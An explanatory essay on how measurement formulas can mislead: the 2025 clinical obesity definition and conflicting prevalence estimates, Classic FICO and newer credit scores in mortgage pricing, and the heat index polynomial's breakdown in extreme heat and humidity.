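1. Use BMI only to screen, with a cutoff suited to the patient's age, sex and ethnicity.
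2. Confirm that the patient has excess fat. The doctor can measure fat directly, for example with an X-ray scan called DEXA, or find a high BMI together with one high value among waist circumference, waist-to-hip ratio and waist-to-height ratio. Two high values out of those three are enough at any BMI. Above a BMI of 40 the doctor can assume excess fat.
3. Take a medical history, examine the patient, and order standard blood tests, including blood sugar, blood fats, and kidney and liver function.
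4. Diagnose clinical obesity if excess fat has impaired an organ or made everyday tasks such as walking, washing or dressing substantially harder than is normal for the patient's age. If neither is true, the patient has preclinical obesity.

For adults the commission lists 18 criteria, any one of which is sufficient if the doctor has ruled out other obvious causes. They include raised blood pressure, interrupted breathing during sleep, heart failure, chronic urinary incontinence, and severe knee or hip pain with stiffness. Another is protein in the urine together with a reduced estimated GFR, so any errors in the kidney equations also affect the new definition.

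Type 2 diabetes is not one of the criteria for clinical obesity. The commissioners argue that it is a disease in its own right, with several possible causes, and that one disease can't logically serve as the test for another. Instead, they accept high blood sugar, high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol, but only if the patient has all three. Someone with obesity and diabetes but normal triglycerides is therefore classed as having preclinical obesity, unless another criterion applies.

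Under this scheme, people with clinical obesity should get treatment promptly, and insurers shouldn't require them to have a second disease before covering it. People with preclinical obesity should mostly get advice and monitoring, with drugs or surgery for those at higher risk.

The new categories rest on expert consensus. At least 90% of the commissioners supported each recommendation, and 76 organisations endorsed the report. But the commissioners relied on narrative reviews of the evidence rather than systematic ones. They also acknowledge that nobody knew how many people had clinical obesity or how often preclinical obesity turns into it.

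### Why estimates of its effect disagree

Researchers soon applied the definition to existing surveys and got results that seem contradictory. *Body Mass Index and Anthropometric Criteria to Assess Obesity* (Al-Roub, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that 75.2% of American adults had obesity, compared with 39.9% by BMI alone. *Researchers report astounding obesity surge* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a similar rise, from about 40% to about 70%, among more than 300,000 Americans. But *Prevalence of pre-clinical and clinical obesity in adults* (Carrillo-Larco, Guzman-Vilca and colleagues, 2025), which covered 142,250 adults in 56 countries, found that the definition lowered prevalence in every country. Among men in Qatar, it dropped from 20.9% to 10.6%.

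The two teams counted different things. Al-Roub and colleagues counted everyone with excess fat, whether or not it had made them ill. They included people with a BMI of 40 or more, those with a BMI of 30 to 40 and one high waist measure, and those with a BMI under 30 and two high waist measures. Everyone with a BMI of 30 or more met these criteria, so the total could not fall below a count based on that cutoff alone. People with a BMI under 30 contributed 34.4 percentage points of the 75.2% total.

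Carrillo-Larco and colleagues counted only people with clinical obesity. To be counted, a person needed either a BMI of 40 or more, or a BMI of 30 or more and a waist of at least half their height. They also needed at least one sign of illness, which could be diabetes, high blood pressure or a total cholesterol of at least 200 mg/dL. Everyone who met these criteria had a BMI of 30 or more, so the total could not exceed the number of people with a BMI in that range.

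Their criteria for illness are also broader than the commission's in some ways and narrower in others. They accepted diabetes alone or high cholesterol alone, neither of which is enough under the commission's rules. But the surveys had no data on sleep, joints or everyday tasks, so people who were ill only in those ways were not counted as ill. The researchers expect their figures are too low overall.

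Two other teams used the same American survey as Al-Roub and colleagues, so their choices are easier to compare. *Prevalence of Clinical Obesity in US Adults* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counted clinical obesity without requiring a high BMI. *Beyond BMI* (Hwang and Laiteerapong, 2026) reported both total and clinical obesity, with and without waist-to-hip ratio.

| Study | Can people with a BMI under 30 count? | Is illness or disability required? | Obesity by BMI | New figure |
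|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Roub and colleagues, US, 2017–2023 | Yes | No | 39.9% | 75.2% |
| Hwang and Laiteerapong, US, 2021–2023 | Yes | No | 42.9% | 76.9% |
| Hwang and Laiteerapong, without waist-to-hip ratio | Yes | No | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| Park and colleagues, US, 2017–2018 | Yes | Yes | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, men in Qatar | No | Yes | 20.9% | 10.6% |

Adding a hip measurement accounts for the difference between 61.0% and 76.9%. Without waist-to-hip ratio, a person with a BMI under 30 must exceed both remaining thresholds. With it, exceeding any two of the three is enough, and the thresholds for the two ratios are low. For example, a man who is 1.75 m tall and weighs 72 kg, with a waist of 90 cm and hips of 98 cm, has a BMI of 23.5 and a waist well under the usual limit of 102 cm. But his waist-to-height ratio is 0.51, above the threshold of 0.50, and his waist-to-hip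 ratio is 0.92, above the threshold of 0.90 for men, so he meets the definition of obesity. The second ratio adds little to the first because both use the same waist measurement as the numerator.

Al-Roub and colleagues found that 80.0% of American adults exceed a waist-to-height ratio of 0.50. When they raised the threshold to 0.60, the share with obesity fell from 75.2% to 58.4%. They concluded that the thresholds need more research and that older people need separate thresholds, because the new criteria classify nearly everyone over 50 as obese.

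Francesco Rubino, who led the commission, objected to the 75% figure. BBC Science Focus' *75 per cent of US adults could be obese under new definition* quotes him as saying that the extra measurements were for people whose BMI is "just below the obesity threshold". The commission's text supports him in one place, which recommends two waist measures for patients with a BMI near the cutoff. But the formal statement that members voted on accepts two waist measures "regardless of BMI", and Al-Roub and colleagues applied it as written, as a programmer probably would.

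Park and colleagues found that 43.8% of adults were obese by BMI and 44.7% had clinical obesity, but only 25.8% met both definitions. The 18.0% who were obese by BMI alone tended to be younger, and the 18.9% who had clinical obesity without a high BMI tended to be older. If an insurer switched from one definition to the other, the number of eligible people would hardly change, but more than a third of all adults would gain or lose eligibility. *Operational Approach to the Lancet 2025 Obesity Framework in Mexican Adults* shows the same mismatch on a smaller scale, as 23.2% of Mexican adults with clinical obesity had a BMI under 30.

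### Delay, diabetes and the limits of automation

The main objection is that the word "preclinical" gives insurers a reason to delay care. Muniyappa, Chukir and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Defining disease or delaying care?*, a critique funded by the Endocrine Society, an association of hormone specialists. Endocrine News' *Could Moving Obesity Diagnosis Beyond BMI Delay Treatment?* quotes their view that new definitions should prioritize wider access to care. The European Association for the Study of Obesity (EASO) has also warned of risks to patient care. Mancini and colleagues are particularly concerned about children, for whom a delay may raise the risk of illness later in life.

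Suppose the man with a BMI of 27.3 has a 92 cm waist. That is above the 90 cm limit for Asian men and 0.54 of his height, so he has excess fat under the commission's rules. He then develops type 2 diabetes, but his triglycerides and blood pressure are normal and he has no other symptoms. The hypothetical insurer's current rule would approve a drug for him. If the insurer replaced it with "approve if clinical obesity", he would lose that approval, because his obesity is still preclinical.

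The commissioners would not want this outcome. They recommend treating obesity of either kind as part of type 2 diabetes care, and they allow for drugs in preclinical obesity when a patient's risk is high. But they also write that preclinical obesity "does not generally require treatment with drugs or surgery", and an insurer that wants to save money can quote that sentence. Using the diagnosis as the only test for coverage could therefore delay treatment. The woman with painful hips, by contrast, did not qualify under the old rule, but the new definition gives her a diagnosis that should be enough for treatment. Whether the new definition is better overall depends on how many patients resemble each of them, which none of the prevalence studies measured.

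The critics' second objection, as summarised by the medical news service epocrates, is that the line between preclinical and clinical obesity may depend on how many tests a doctor orders. The American surveys support this objection. Park and colleagues classified 46% of adults with excess fat as preclinical, while Hwang and Laiteerapong, using data for 2017–2020, put the share at about 12%. Hwang and Laiteerapong's list of conditions also included breathing, bladder, joint and reproductive problems, which probably explains much of the difference. A patient could thus be diagnosed with clinical obesity at a well-equipped hospital but not at a small clinic. Rubino and colleagues acknowledge that access to tests will vary, but reply that doctors diagnose many other chronic diseases from lists of signs and symptoms.

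Software could handle the second step of the definition if it had the measurements, but family doctors and hospitals don't routinely record waist and hip size. The fourth step is much harder to automate, because software can find knee pain in a record but can't easily distinguish pain caused by excess weight from pain caused by an old injury or age. Survey researchers face the same difficulty, since they can't examine participants to rule out other causes. Park and colleagues classified 84% of Americans aged 80 or over as having clinical obesity, though only 31% were obese by BMI. Some of those people surely have high blood pressure or trouble walking for reasons unrelated to fat. An insurer that automated the definition this way would make the same mistake with individual claims. If it left the judgement to doctors instead, it would have to pay for the examinations.

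## Classic FICO credit scores in mortgage underwriting

American mortgage lenders have relied on Classic FICO, a family of credit scores, for nearly 30 years. Unlike body mass index, which uses the same two measurements for everyone, a credit score uses whatever lenders have reported about a person. That may be decades of loans or one recently opened credit card, and the resulting three-digit number doesn't show how much information went into it. The lenders' regulator is now bringing in two newer scores, but a better formula can remove only part of the old score's error because much of it comes from the records.

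### From credit records to points

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect reports from American lenders on who owes what and who has paid. Companies such as FICO supply the formulas that turn these records into scores. The scores are meant to measure a person's risk of default, and lenders and researchers usually check them against whether the person falls at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next two years. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists five main inputs: the number of accounts, the length of the credit history, past defaults, current balances and the mix of loan types.

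To build a score, analysts take many people's records from one date, look up who defaulted over the next two years and fit a regression to the odds of repayment:

odds = chance of repaying / chance of default

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The x terms are entries in the file and the b terms are coefficients. The offset and factor only set the scale. Suppose a company wants 700 to mean repayment odds of 20 to 1, and every extra 40 points to double the odds. The factor is then 40 / ln 2 = 57.7, and the offset is 700 − 57.7 × ln 20 = 527. On this invented scale, a borrower with a 5% risk of default has odds of 19 to 1 and scores 697, while one with a 10% risk has odds of 9 to 1 and scores 654.

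Because the scale is logarithmic, each entry in the file can add or subtract a fixed number of points. An entry that halves the odds of repayment always lowers the score by 40 points, but its effect on the risk of default depends on the borrower's starting score. The risk rises from 4.8% to 9.1% for someone at 700, and from 0.6% to 1.2% for someone at 820.

A given score corresponds to the same odds of default only under conditions like those in the original data. *Cracking the tape* (2026), an analysis of 46 million mortgages by the actuarial firm Milliman, shows much higher default rates at the same scores when the data include the COVID-19 pandemic. The scores still ranked borrowers by risk, with fewer defaults at higher scores.

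### How Classic FICO entered the mortgage rules

Classic FICO is the industry's name for three versions of the FICO score, one for each bureau: Equifax Beacon 5.0, the Experian/Fair Isaac Risk Model V2 and TransUnion's FICO Risk Score, Classic 04. FICO keeps the coefficients secret and has never fully described the populations it used to derive them. All three versions date from the mid-2000s or earlier, so their data predate the 2008 financial crisis.

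Classic FICO scores became standard in mortgage underwriting because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Lenders that want to sell loans to them have to follow their rules. In the mid-1990s both companies introduced software that assesses mortgage applications automatically and began asking lenders for FICO scores. In 2008 they added upfront fees, called loan-level price adjustments, that depend on the score. The fees change at fixed cutoffs, mostly 20 points apart.

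According to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), the lender takes the middle of each borrower's three scores, or the lower one if there are only two, and then uses the lowest of these for the loan. If one member of a couple has scores of 690, 702 and 731, and the other has 655, 668 and 671, their middle scores are 702 and 668, so the couple pays the fee for 668. An error in one bureau's file may therefore make no difference, while an error that appears in two files can determine the fee for both borrowers.

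For decades the companies generally required a score of at least 620. Fannie Mae dropped this minimum in November 2025 for loans that go through its software, Desktop Underwriter, according to the consumer guide *FICO 10T vs Classic FICO*. The software assesses risk itself and already considers rent payments and past changes in balances when that information is available. The score still determines the fee, and a difference of half a percentage point on a $300,000 loan costs the borrower $1,500.

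### How a thin file hurts a good borrower

A lender with little information about an applicant has to fall back on what it knows about applicants in general. Statisticians write this as

estimate = r × signal + (1 − r) × average

The signal is the risk estimated from the person's own record. The reliability r ranges from 0 for an uninformative record to 1 for a perfect one. Blattner and Nelson use a version of this formula in their model of a mortgage lender, where r depends on how noisy the signal is relative to the actual spread of risk among applicants.

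In a hypothetical market with an average default risk of 10%, two applicants each have a true risk of 5%, and both their records indicate that figure. The first applicant has a long file with a reliability of 0.9, and the second has a thin file with a reliability of 0.5.

| File | Calculation | Estimated risk | Decision at a 7% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, r = 0.9 | 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% | 5.5% | Approve |
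| Thin, r = 0.5 | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% | 7.5% | Reject |

Blattner and Nelson apply the formula to log odds instead of percentages. That gives 5.4% and 7.1%, and the same two decisions.

The lender's estimate passes a calibration check, because about 7.5% of all applicants whose thin files look like this one will default. It is like the invented fall index, which gave the same score to two 75-year-olds although one of them was nearly blind. Thin files make good borrowers look riskier than they are and bad borrowers look safer. An applicant with a true risk of 15%, for example, gets an estimate of 14.5% with the long file and 12.5% with the thin one. When the limit is below the average risk, as it is here, this mainly hurts good borrowers.

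### Evidence from 50 million credit files

Blattner and Nelson measured how much this matters in the American mortgage market. They linked TransUnion records on 50 million anonymous consumers from 2009 to 2017 to property deeds, marketing data and information on lenders. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of Classic FICO that uses the same kind of records, so their results apply to Classic FICO only by analogy.

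Blattner and Nelson's main obstacle was that rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on. Leaving them out would have distorted the comparison, because lenders don't reject at random. Blattner and Nelson instead looked at whether each applicant, approved or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these debts was a good guide to mortgage default.

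The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people by risk, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest. These groups are approximate because the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses and used the bureau's income estimates.

A poor formula could cause this gap, either because the same entries mean different things in different groups or because the majority dominates the data. Blattner and Nelson tested both ideas by building their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables and methods from simple regression to machine learning. They fitted a separate model for each group, which fair-lending law would not allow a lender to do, and then reweighted the data so that the groups counted equally. Neither step changed the gap much.

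Differences in the credit files explained more of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups. Together these differences accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap, according to what Blattner and Nelson call a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

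The other half of the gap is harder to explain. It is concentrated among people with no past defaults, so the scores are worse at predicting a first default for minority and low-income borrowers. These borrowers may use payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan records to the models did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson think less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict in these groups. If so, longer credit files would close only part of the gap.

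### What better information would change

To estimate the effect on approvals, Blattner and Nelson needed to know the default risk of borrowers who were only just approved. They estimated it from the extra loans that banks make just before examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages lending in poorer areas. If a bank makes 10 extra loans before its examination and 3 of them default, borrowers at the edge of approval have a default risk of 30%. The larger the gap between their default risk and the average borrower's, the more the lender must have known about its applicants.

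Minority borrowers at the edge of approval defaulted at a similar rate to other borrowers, 6.9% compared with 6.3%, so lenders don't appear to have held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. But the error in minority applicants' credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as the error in other applicants' scores. About 35% of minority applicants got a loan, compared with more than 50% of others. In the model, making the scores equally precise raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half of this gap.

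For low-income applicants, the same improvement added only 0.8 points, because better information also identified more of the bad risks. This estimate is also less certain, since the effect of the bank examinations on lending to low-income borrowers was statistically weak. In both groups, the other information that lenders collect, such as income and home equity, already prevents some mistakes. When Blattner and Nelson removed it from the model and left only the credit score, the gap between the groups in the share of good borrowers whom lenders turned away widened.

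### Testing the newer scores

The replacements for Classic FICO are FICO Score 10T, from the same company, and VantageScore 4.0, from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Both use "trended" data, which show how a borrower's balances have changed over time, and both can count rent payments. Classic FICO predates trended data, which all three bureaus have supplied only since 2011, according to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*. These additions could help in cases where a new formula alone would not. But trended data reveal little about a person who has hardly any accounts, and rent counts only if someone reports it to the bureaus.

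On 1 July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published FICO 10T scores for loans they had bought between April 2013 and September 2025, along with more VantageScore 4.0 scores. This let outsiders compare Classic FICO and both newer scores with how the loans performed. Most comparisons use measures that the two companies chose when they invited new scores. The K-S statistic is the largest gap, across all cutoffs, between the share of defaulters who score below the cutoff and the share of other borrowers who do. The Gini coefficient is 2 × AUC − 1. Bottom decile lift measures how concentrated defaults are in the lowest-scoring tenth of borrowers.

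Nearly every study has a sponsor with a commercial interest in the result. FICO commissioned Milliman to run the main test of the July data, which Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana (2026) report in *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power*. FICO also commissioned an earlier test on credit-bureau data, Glowacki and Huff's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *FICO 10T Tops VantageScore 4.0 In New Mortgage Study* gives the margins from that earlier test, which came out on 4 May 2026, the same day VantageScore (2026) announced that its own analysis had found the opposite.

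Comparisons with Classic FICO conflict. VantageScore (2025) found its own score clearly better than Classic FICO. A FICO white paper, described in National Mortgage Professional's *FICO Fires Back*, found a large improvement from Classic FICO to FICO 10T. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argued in National Mortgage News that Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 are almost equal.

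| Study | Who paid for it or ran it | Scores compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowacki and Huff, May 2026 | FICO | 10T and VantageScore 4.0 | 10T better by over 8% in government-insured loans |
| Glowacki and colleagues, July 2026 | FICO | 10T and VantageScore 4.0 | 10T's K-S about 5% higher outside the pandemic years |
| VantageScore, May 2026 | VantageScore | VantageScore 4.0 and 10T | VantageScore 4.0 better |
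| VantageScore, July 2025 | VantageScore | VantageScore 4.0 and Classic | VantageScore 4.0 predicts 11.2% more defaults |
| FICO, 2025 | FICO | 10T and Classic | 10T's K-S 18.8% higher |
| AEI | AEI | VantageScore 4.0 and Classic | Nearly equal |

VantageScore replied to AEI, also in National Mortgage News, that analysts at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Bloomberg Intelligence and the rating agency KBRA had all rated its score above Classic FICO. In *Missing the Mark* (2024), VantageScore had earlier called a comparison by the Urban Institute, another think tank, "quantitatively flawed". According to AEI, that comparison found a difference of just one percentage point in the share of defaults that each score places in its bottom tenth.

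The best evidence for choosing between the two new scores may be the advice of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which lose money when a score fails. National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* reports that they recommended approving only FICO 10T, according to documents that a housing-finance trade group obtained under freedom of information law. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved VantageScore 4.0 as well. Their advice and the Milliman results, which anyone can now check against public data, make it likely that FICO 10T ranks mortgage borrowers somewhat better than VantageScore 4.0.

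This evidence doesn't show whether either score helps people with thin files. The July data contain only loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, nearly all from borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 620 or more, so they leave out the people whom a noisy score had shut out. The missing loans also make Classic FICO look worse than it is. Without most scores below 620, it has less variation with which to predict defaults, while the remaining borrowers can still have low scores on another scale. FICO calls this truncation and blames it for VantageScore's apparent lead over Classic FICO.

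The closest evidence on thin files is FICO's comparison for first-time buyers, which gives FICO Score 10T an advantage of more than 10% over VantageScore 4.0. But first-time buyers don't necessarily have thin files, and these buyers had also already qualified under Classic FICO. A proper test would repeat Blattner and Nelson's method with the new scores, include rejected as well as approved applicants, and compare the AUC by group and by number of accounts.

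### From the 2018 law to the 2028 target

Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FHFA began work on replacing Classic FICO in 2014. Congress made this work a legal duty through section 310 of a 2018 banking law, which required standards for validating credit scores and considering new ones, according to Dodd Frank Update. In October 2022, FHFA approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. ABA Banking Journal reported at the time that lenders would have to deliver both scores with every loan and could use reports from two credit bureaus instead of three.

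The change was then delayed. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* gives early 2024 as the original target. Freddie Mac's log of announcements, *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*, shows FHFA postponing the change to late 2025 and then, in January 2025, to a date "to be determined". In July 2025 FHFA replaced the two-score plan with one that let lenders use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. FICO 10T was not yet an option, partly because FICO did not agree to release the model's historical scores until December 2025.

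On 22 April 2026, FHFA announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would accept VantageScore 4.0 from approved lenders, initially 21 of them according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. On 4 September, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, opened the score to all lenders, ending a trial limited to 50 lenders (Once (2026), *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*).

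Lenders adopted VantageScore quickly. Its share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to the company's own figures, reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). An earlier figure of over 9% for May to August doesn't fit well with the 5%, so the growth is more certain than the exact share.

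FICO 10T follows more slowly. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) gives the target dates that FHFA published in November 2026. Pilot lenders are to deliver the first loans in December 2027, a limited rollout is to follow in April 2028, and nearly all lenders should be able to use the score from September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans to first-time buyers, will accept both new scores from January 2027. Classic FICO remains valid throughout. FHFA expects to retire it eventually but gives no date (*Credit Scores*).

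If the last target holds, the change will be complete ten years after the law and almost six years after the approval. VantageScore 4.0 already has a successor. Wolak (2026), in *VantageScore 5.0 launches as new tri-bureau credit score*, reports that the new version uses data from after 2020 and that its makers claim it predicts up to 9% better.

### Everything attached to the score

Adopting a new credit score is harder than computing one. Before lenders could use a new score, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to revise their selling guides, underwriting software and the systems through which they receive loans. Software companies had to update the programs that lenders use to process applications. FICO 10T also requires new price tables and changes to the capital and eligibility rules for private mortgage insurers. Investors needed years of historical scores because their models for predicting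 defaults and early repayments use Classic FICO as an input. Milliman warns them not to put a new score into an old model without recalibrating the model.

In 2023 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published a new loan file format in case they needed to record several scores for each loan. For now they use the old format, with a single score and a special code that marks loans with a VantageScore. The same field therefore holds two different indices, and a developer who trains a model on these files and ignores the code will treat a VantageScore of 700 and a Classic FICO score of 700 as the same measurement.

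### Two scores on one price table

Since 1 October 2026, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have used the same fee table for Classic FICO scores and VantageScores. Until then, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that Pulte said separate price tables made "zero sense".

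FICO says the 20 points corrected for a difference in calibration, meaning that the same score indicated a higher risk of default on VantageScore's scale. FICO has an interest in saying so, but Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report on VantageScore's own website, also finds that the two scales attach different risks to the same number, particularly at the extremes. On the invented scale above, 20 points change the odds by a factor of 1.41. If they were left in, a borrower with a 5% risk would get the price meant for a 3.6% risk. The ranking measures in the sponsored studies can't detect a uniform shift like this.

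Individual borrowers can see much larger differences. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, gave the example of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. The deduction used to lower their VantageScore to 688, two price bands above their FICO score, but without it they are now three bands above. Milliman's comparison of VantageScore 4.0 with FICO 10T suggests that the two new scores will also often disagree. Only 51.8% of the 46 million loans fell in the same price band under both, and about 19% were at least two bands apart.

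Since a lender can choose the score for each loan, it will tend to choose the higher one. Suppose two scores each miss a borrower's correct value by 20 points, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and their errors are independent. The higher score is then 20 points too high three times out of four and 20 points too low once, so it is 10 points too high on average, even though each score is right on average. FICO makes this objection to VantageScore, but it would apply equally to a choice that included FICO 10T.

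Many borrowers gain. Rocket Mortgage, another large lender, says that customers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. FICO counters that 33% of first-time buyers would move to a worse price band under VantageScore 4.0, but a lender can avoid this by using Classic FICO for those customers. If the chosen scores understate risk, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their investors bear the cost, which may later reach other borrowers through higher fees or interest rates.

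The abandoned plan to require both new scores would have prevented this selection and used more information. Milliman found that among borrowers with similar FICO 10T scores, those with higher VantageScores defaulted less, and vice versa. A borrower with 642 on one score and 708 on the other is probably less risky than someone with 642 on both but riskier than someone with 708 on both. Averaging the two scores, after putting them on the same scale, would be a fairer basis for pricing the loan than using the higher one.

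### People without a score

Classic FICO can't score some people because they have too little recent credit history. VantageScore 4.0 covers about 33 million more American adults than Classic FICO or FICO 10T, according to Once. About 24 million of them have dormant files, and 77% of those rank as near prime or prime, the middle and upper grades of credit risk. Nearly 5 million of the 33 million are ready for a mortgage, according to VantageScore's own 2025 study. FICO replies that VantageScore reaches these people by applying looser criteria to the same data, and that more scores don't mean more approvals.

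Having a score removes one obstacle, since a lender's software may be unable to price an application without one. But a score based on a dormant file is still an estimate from very little evidence. If its reliability is low, a good borrower who previously had no score may get a mediocre one, because the formula pulls their estimated risk towards the average, as it did for the applicant whose 5% risk looked like 7.5%.

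Only more information about the person can fix this, and lending produces much of that information. An approved applicant builds up years of mortgage payments, which make the next score more accurate, while a rejected applicant goes on paying rent, which often nobody reports. Blattner and Nelson use the term "credit score hysteresis" for this cycle, in which unequal access to credit today leaves unequal records that lead to unequal access later. Regular reporting of rent payments could interrupt the cycle for tenants who pay on time, but it would also put missed payments on other tenants' records.

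## The heat index beyond the range it was built for

The heat index turns temperature and humidity into a single "feels like" temperature, which forecasters and employers use to judge when heat is dangerous. It began as a set of physical equations for one imaginary person and used no records of illness or death, whereas researchers fitted the kidney equations and credit scores to data on real people. The equations gave no answer for very hot and humid air, so the US National Weather Service extended a curve it had fitted to milder conditions. In the worst American heat waves, that curve gives values about 20°F too low.

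### Steadman's walker in the shade

Robert Steadman, a physicist who taught in a university textiles department, published the heat index in 1979 as a measure of "sultriness". He based it on an imaginary person who, according to *The Heat Index "Equation"* (Rothfusz, 1990), is 5 feet 7 inches tall, weighs 147 pounds and walks at 3.1 miles an hour in a light breeze. The person stays in the shade, has unlimited water and is in perfect health.

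This person has to keep a core temperature of 98.6°F. As the air warms, they first take off clothing. When there is none left to take off, their body sends more blood to the skin, which warms the skin and helps it shed heat. At that stage the heat balance for each square metre of skin is:

Q − Qᵥ = (Tₛ − Tₐ) / Rₐ + (pₛ − pₐ) / Zₐ

Q is the heat that walking produces, 180 watts, and Qᵥ is the heat lost through breathing. Tₛ and Tₐ are the temperatures of the skin and the air, and pₛ and pₐ are their vapour pressures, which measure how much water vapour is present. Rₐ is the resistance of the thin layer of air around the body to heat, and Zₐ is its resistance to vapour. The first term on the right is the heat lost directly to the air, and it turns negative when the air is hotter than the skin. The second is the heat lost by evaporating sweat, and it shrinks as the air gets more humid.

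Steadman counted combinations of temperature and humidity as equally hot if they required the same blood flow. The heat index of a combination is the temperature that would require the same blood flow in air with a vapour pressure of 1.6 kilopascals (kPa), his standard for comfortable humidity. For example, air at 86°F and 70% relative humidity has a heat index of 94°F.

In his table, Steadman left the hottest and most humid conditions blank. At 80% humidity, the values stop at 88°F. In his equations, sweat leaves the skin only by evaporating, and beyond a certain point there would have to be more vapour at the skin's surface than can physically exist there. He thought weather that hot and humid was too rare to matter.

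### The Weather Service polynomial

In 1990 Lans Rothfusz of the Weather Service wrote a short technical note for forecasters whose callers kept asking for the heat index equation. He explained that no single equation existed, only Steadman's model, and offered an approximation that he had obtained by regression on Steadman's table:

HI = −42.379 + 2.04901523T + 10.14333127R − 0.22475541TR − 0.00683783T² − 0.05481717R² + 0.00122874T²R + 0.00085282TR² − 0.00000199T²R²

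T is the air temperature in °F and R is the relative humidity in percent. Rothfusz gave the error as ±1.3°F. His note also lists the assumptions behind the table, including that sweat does not drip from the body.

The Weather Service later added small corrections for very dry and very humid air, and a simpler formula for values below about 80°F. With these corrections, the polynomial stays within about 4°F of Steadman's published values. Like the invented fall index, it still returns a number for conditions outside the range of its data. The Weather Prediction Center warns in *The Heat Index Equation* that the polynomial "is not valid for extreme temperature and relative humidity conditions" beyond Steadman's data, but the Weather Service's public chart includes such conditions.

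Other software copied the formula. Johns Hopkins' *heat index algorithm* describes a version for health researchers who process thousands of weather observations at once. Gill Instruments prints the same coefficients in the manual for one of its weather stations. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) uses the polynomial to judge AI weather forecasts, so errors in a model's humidity forecasts during extreme heat can look smaller than they are.

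The polynomial also fails in the cold. If a program uses the polynomial's own result to decide whether it applies, the program reports a heat index of 166°F for a freezing day with 70% humidity. The Weather Service's published procedure avoids this by using the result of a simpler formula to decide.

### Letting the sweat drip

Yi-Chuan Lu and David Romps, of the University of California, Berkeley, realised that Steadman's equations failed where sweat reaches the skin faster than it can evaporate. The excess should simply drip off. Lu and Romps (2022), in *Extending the Heat Index*, rebuilt the calculation on this basis:

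1. Calculate the vapour pressure at the skin as Steadman did.
2. Calculate the highest vapour pressure that sweat can produce at that skin temperature, which is 90% of the value for pure water because sweat is salty.
3. Use the lower of the two, and let any remaining sweat drip away.
4. Find the blood flow that keeps the core at 98.6°F. If no blood flow is enough, calculate how fast the core warms instead.
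5. Find the temperature that would produce the same blood flow or the same warming at 1.6 kPa. This is the heat index.

Where Steadman's table has values, the new ones differ by less than 2°F. Beyond it, the extension adds several bodily states.

| Heat index | What happens to the ideal walker | In Steadman's model? |
|---|---|---|
| 57–78°F | Adjusts clothing | Yes |
| 78°F to between 95 and 140°F, depending on humidity | Wears nothing, and blood flow to the skin rises | Yes |
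| From there to 161°F | Sweat drips, and blood flow rises steeply | No |
| 161–184°F | Core temperature rises to the range of heat exhaustion | No |
| 184–200°F | Core temperature rises to the range of heat stroke | No |
| Above 200°F | Core temperature becomes fatal if the exposure lasts | No |

The extension unrealistically assumes that blood flow has no upper limit. But when Lu and Romps capped it at 7.8 litres a minute, the highest rate recorded, the index changed by less than 4°F even in the most extreme conditions.

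### Midway airport, July 1995

At noon on one day of the July 1995 heat wave, Chicago's Midway airport recorded 100°F and 55% humidity. The terms of the polynomial, in order, are:

−42.4 + 204.9 + 557.9 − 1,236.2 − 68.4 − 165.8 + 675.8 + 258.0 − 60.2 = 123.6

The result is the small difference left after large terms nearly cancel. The regression keeps it close to Steadman's values inside the table, but nothing constrains it outside the table.

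Steadman's own equations fail at this point. They give a vapour pressure at the skin of about 4.9 kPa, but sweat at that skin temperature can produce only about 4.6 kPa. If the excess sweat drips off, the equations have a solution with the skin at 93°F and a blood flow of about 1.5 litres a minute, compared with a normal 0.57. In air at the reference humidity, the walker would need the same blood flow at 141°F. The table shows the heat gained and lost in the two situations, in watts per square metre of skin.

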